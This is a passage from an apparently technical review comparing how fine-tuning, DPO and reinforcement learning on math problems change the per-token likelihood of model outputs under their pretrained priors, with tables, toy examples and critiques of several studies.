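Surprisal was lower than at the pretrained stage on all ten prompts for Zephyr and on eight or nine of the ten for OLMo-2. The 95% intervals for the OLMo-2 changes all exclude zero.

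The fall in surprisal came from supervised fine-tuning. Surprisal then rose slightly after DPO, for which the fine-tuned model is the prior, by 0.04 nats per token in OLMo-2 and 0.02 in Zephyr. For OLMo-2, the intervals for the change from the pretrained stage overlap heavily, running from −0.25 to −0.10 after fine-tuning and from −0.19 to −0.06 after DPO.

The scoring model is also a stand-in for the real prior. Average surprisal under an outside model *s* is

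$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log s(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, s)$$

for the aligned model's text, and *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*s*) for the prior's. If the prior did the scoring, the divergence term for its own text would vanish, which would make that text look more predictable. Surprisal can therefore fall under an outside model and still rise under the prior. Zephyr's fall of half a nat leaves more room for this error than OLMo-2's fall of 0.13 to 0.18.

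### Scoring stories with the writer's own family

Nik Khah and Bahreini also compared each family's own models. For every story, they took the surprisal per token under the family's final model and subtracted the surprisal per token under its pretrained model. A negative value means training made the story more probable.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +0.434 | +0.243 |
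| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.121 | −0.139 |
| DPO | −0.567 | −0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | −0.581 | no such stage |

The order from pretrained to fine-tuned to DPO held in all ten prompts for both families. However, this quantity is the log-ratio of the prior's probability to the final model's, divided by length, which is the negative of the implicit reward at β = 1, divided by length. It measures how the two models' probabilities for a story differ, not how high either probability is. Between fine-tuning and DPO, the OLMo-2 figure fell by 0.45, while surprisal under the outside model rose slightly.

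The signs in the first and last rows are also close to guaranteed. A model's own samples are, on average, at least as probable under that model as under any other, because a KL divergence can't be negative. Nik Khah and Bahreini warn of this and rely more on the middle stages. The stories by OLMo-2's fine-tuned and DPO models still fall in the expected order, even though neither model scored them. Zephyr has only one such stage, because its DPO model is also its final model.

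The last value in each column estimates the KL divergence of the final model from the pretrained one, which is about 0.58 nats per token for OLMo-2 and 0.33 for Zephyr. By the entropy identity, the final model's stories are more likely under the pretrained model than the pretrained model's own stories only if the final model's self-scored surprisal is lower than the pretrained model's by more than this divergence. That would be a large drop for OLMo-2, whose pretrained stories average 1.92 nats under an outside scorer, so it is uncertain whether its final model's stories are more or less likely under its own prior.

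Some of the drift is a style that many chatbots share. Nik Khah and Bahreini computed the same difference for each family's stories with the other family's models, and the two differences correlated at 0.68 for OLMo-2 stories and 0.80 for Zephyr stories. Subtracting one from the other left the family-specific part, which was 0.69 of the 1.02 nats between OLMo-2's extreme stages and 0.26 of the 0.57 nats between Zephyr's.

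### Whether the same training changes judges

If post-training also taught models to prefer predictable text when judging, developers who used their judgments as a reward would sharpen the next model further. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for this preference by giving each checkpoint 200 pairs of stories from the other model family. They measured the probability of choosing each story, averaged it over both display orders, and regressed it on the difference in surprisal between the two stories, holding length fixed.

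The judges' preferences barely changed when they were asked which story was better. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The upper 95% bound on the growth was 2.7 points for a typical pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. Every pair compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable text can't be separated from a preference for a particular stage's writing. The bounds are also based on only ten prompts.

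Nik Khah and Bahreini asked judges which was more creative, a story or the same words in random order. Both pretrained models preferred the story, but none of the five trained judges did, and Zephyr's fine-tuned model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Scrambled words are extremely unlikely under any competent language model, so a reward based on that judge's answers could have a negative covariance with prior log-likelihood simply because the judge accepts nonsense.

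### Temperature can outweigh training

In a follow-up with twelve prompts, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make Zephyr's final model write less predictable stories. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increased surprisal under the OLMo-2 pretrained model by an average of 0.77 nats per token over 20 pairs. In the main experiment, training had lowered it by 0.51. The comparison is rough because the prompts and length limits differed, but it suggests that a modest increase in temperature can make Zephyr's text less predictable than it was before training.

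In a blind reading of four pairs of stories, the two authors preferred the ordinary story to the one sampled at a higher temperature every time. One higher-temperature story included a river that appeared on a map, then a question about why the river was missing from that map. Four pairs are very little evidence, but the result points in the opposite direction from the Llama 2 experiment, where higher temperatures raised average reward.

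Instructing the model to write something with less than a 10% probability did not raise surprisal, which changed by −0.03 nats per token and rose in only 11 of 29 pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the model wrote melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, to which a pretrained model may well assign high probability.

### Mathematical answers after training on correctness

The reasoning studies have a cleaner design in that their main experiments apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, so the model that scores the text is also the one that training started from.

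*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with GRPO. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under the pretrained model, the trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the pretrained model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the pretrained model's distribution.

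That wording overstates what was measured, even apart from the small sample. An answer of 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.2 nats has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, so in practice the pretrained model would never write that exact answer. Low perplexity means the trained model's answers, token by token, aren't unusual for the pretrained model.

Karan and Du made the same comparison on the 500 problems of MATH500, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They divided each answer's log-likelihood under the pretrained model by the answer's length. The GRPO model's answers clustered tightly at the highest values, and those from their power sampler were nearly as high but more spread out. The power sampler is designed to favor likely text, yet GRPO produced text of higher per-token likelihood after training with only a correctness reward.

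Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, ran GRPO for 500 steps without a KL penalty and sampled answers to a subset of MATH500 at successive checkpoints. The perplexity of these answers under the pretrained model fell during training. Since no penalty pulled the model toward its prior, the rise in likelihood must have come from the reward and how GRPO learns from it.

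They also scored the pretrained model's answers under each checkpoint, and those answers became less likely, including the correct ones. The same happens with the concentrated model from the earlier three-string example. Its text is more likely under the prior than the prior's own text is, but the log-likelihood of the prior's text falls from −1.03 under the prior to −1.55 under the concentrated model. Finding that human or pretrained text becomes less likely under an aligned model therefore does not show whether the aligned model's own text has become less likely under the prior.

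A loss of entropy can explain both directions. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of about 0.47 for the pretrained model and 0.22 for the trained model, both at a temperature of 0.6. They had to raise the trained model's temperature to 0.9 to match the pretrained model's entropy. By the entropy identity, the trained model's text at 0.6 would be more likely per token under the pretrained model than the pretrained model's own samples at that temperature, unless its divergence from the pretrained model exceeded theirs by more than 0.25 per token.

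### Why training without a penalty favors likely answers

With a right-or-wrong reward, the tilted distribution keeps the prior's relative probabilities among correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues explain why plain reinforcement learning does not preserve them. The model learns from its own samples, so training rarely reinforces a correct answer that the model rarely writes. The more common of two correct answers becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

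Suppose each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of average reward with respect to the score of answer *i* is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_q[r]}{\partial z_i} = q_i\,\big(r_i - \mathbb{E}_q[r]\big)$$

The bracket is the same for two correct answers, so the more probable one gains score faster, in proportion to its probability. In the example below, A and B are correct and C is wrong. Both kinds of training continue until the model is right 99% of the time.

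| Model | A | B | C | Average prior log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −1.03 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | −0.96 |
| Small gradient steps, no penalty | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.78 |

The tilted distribution keeps the prior's ratio of 2.5 to 1 between A and B. Gradient steps raise it to 10 to 1, and with further training B would eventually disappear. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but gradient steps raise likelihood by 0.25 nats, while the tilt raises it by only 0.07. Much of the rise in the GRPO experiments could therefore come from the learning process rather than from correct answers tending to be more likely than wrong ones.

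Real networks share their parameters across all answers and problems, so the scores can't move independently. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates on one batch of problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers to other problems. Accuracy fell mostly on problems whose correct answers had been unlikely under the pretrained model.

A weak KL penalty may not prevent this loss of variety, which adds little to the penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, but the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts fell well below that of the run without a penalty.

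### Solutions the pretrained model did not find

In one measurement, trained models' answers were much less likely under the prior. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, a method that gives hard problems more weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average probability μ of solving a problem, while MaxRL approximately maximizes the average of log μ. The gradient of log μ is 1/μ times that of μ, so with unlimited sampling, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time. With 16 sampled answers per problem, as in the main experiments, the ratio is about 7. For GRPO, it is about 5.

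The test used Qwen3-4B-Base and versions of it trained with GRPO and MaxRL, both without a KL penalty. Each model wrote 4,096 answers to each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. The pretrained and GRPO models each solved 23 problems at least once. The MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither other model solved. Its 15 correct answers to those three problems had far higher perplexity under the pretrained model than 15 wrong answers the pretrained model had written.

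Choosing problems the pretrained model never solved does little to guarantee this result. If the model fails all 4,096 attempts at a problem, its chance of a correct answer is probably below 0.07%, a log-probability of about −7 nats. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that adds less than 0.01 nats per token, far too little to cause a large gap in perplexity. The answers therefore do seem to contain steps to which the pretrained model assigned low probability.

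The control group is a bigger problem. It consists of the pretrained model's own text, which naturally has low perplexity under that model, and the evaluation sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which lowers perplexity further. The MaxRL model's wrong answers to the same problems would have been a better comparison, because they would show whether only its new solutions had high perplexity or everything it wrote did.

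The 15 answers are too few to determine an average. They make up about 0.1% of the 12,288 attempts at the three problems, so even if each were 1,000 nats less likely than the rest, they would lower the average by only 1.2 nats. The MaxRL models kept higher entropy and wrote longer answers than the GRPO models, and both differences tend to lower total prior log-likelihood. MaxRL's typical text could therefore be less likely than GRPO's, but these 15 answers can't show whether it is less likely than the pretrained model's.

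### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

Researchers use results like these to argue about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only sharpens what it already does. Much of the evidence concerns pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In one run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On the 2024 AIME, the GRPO-trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the pretrained model solved.

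Coverage and prior log-likelihood can change separately. Suppose the prior solves a problem 1% of the time, and its correct answers average −60 nats while its wrong ones average −50. Training that only selects the correct answers adds no solutions that the prior could not already write, but it lowers average prior log-likelihood from −50.1 to −60 nats. A finding that training adds no new solutions therefore doesn't imply that the trained model's text is more likely under the prior, and the MaxRL model's new solutions don't imply that its text is less likely.

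In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested whether sharpening explains the gains in accuracy. They trained the same models with two different rewards, correctness and the answer's total log-likelihood under the starting model. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 58.3% before this training.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
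|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the starting model | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Same, with answer length fixed during training | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correctness | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Using total log-likelihood as the reward helped at first, but accuracy later collapsed because this reward favors short answers. If the starting model gives a probability of one in a billion to ending its answer immediately, the empty answer has a log-likelihood of about −21 nats. A sound 600-token solution with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token has a log-likelihood of −180 nats. The training reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so the problem was the choice of reward rather than a failure to optimize it.

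Two ways of sharpening during sampling did worse than ordinary sampling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on harder competitions, while training on correctness consistently improved accuracy. This training also improved pass@*k*, unlike the training Yue and colleagues studied. Combining the correctness reward with a mildly sharpened prior (raised to the power 1.25) sometimes helped a little more.

Mittal and colleagues make a good case that correctness rewards do more than maximize total likelihood. This is consistent with the perplexity results, because a model can learn which answers are right and, as a by-product, write text that is more likely per token.

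### How the findings fit together

All five sets of measurements use per-token likelihood.

| Trained model's text | Scoring model | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories after fine-tuning and DPO | Other family's pretrained model | 1,389 stories in all, 10 prompts | More likely than pretrained stories |
| GRPO answers, AIME 2024 | Own pretrained model | 2 problems, 16 answers per model to each | Similar to the likelier pretrained answers |
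| GRPO answers, MATH500 | Own pretrained model | 500 problems | Clustered at the highest likelihoods |
| GRPO answers during training | Own pretrained model | Subset of MATH500 | More likely as training continued |
| MaxRL answers to newly solved problems | Own pretrained model | 15 answers, 3 problems | Much less likely than wrong pretrained answers |

The three GRPO results contradict the general claim that training for reward makes text less likely under the prior, when likelihood is measured as a per-token average. The study with 500 problems is the strongest evidence, and the one with two problems adds little on its own. All three studies concern mathematics, and they mostly use models from the Qwen family. The story results contradict the claim for the whole of training, from pretraining through DPO, though the doubt about the outside scorer applies here. For the DPO step alone, they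 weakly support the claim.

These results count against the broader reading of Proposition 1 of Tan and colleagues, in which alignment raises reward by lowering the text's likelihood under the prior. They don't refute the proposition itself, which concerns corpora from a single aligned model. The judge experiment, the coverage results and the accuracy comparisons by Mittal and colleagues don't test the broader reading, because none of them compares the likelihood under the prior of text from trained and untrained models.

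Total log-likelihood could still fall when per-token likelihood rises, if the text gets longer. Karan and Du's GRPO answers averaged 671 tokens, while the pretrained model's averaged 600. To a first approximation, the longer answers have a higher total only if their surprisal per token is at least 11% lower. In the story experiment, DPO would cancel its per-token gain if it lengthened stories by about 32% for Zephyr or 8% for OLMo-2. The experiment can't show whether DPO lengthens stories this much, because it cut every story off at 220 tokens.

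The kind of reward matters too. A checker gives every correct answer the same score, so unpenalized training can converge on the most likely one. A learned reward model also scores acceptable answers differently from one another and may score long or unusual ones higher, which could lower total likelihood. The Llama 2 models could be used to test this. Tan and colleagues sampled only from the aligned model, but sampling 2,000 more texts from its prior, with the same prompts and sampling settings, would allow a comparison.
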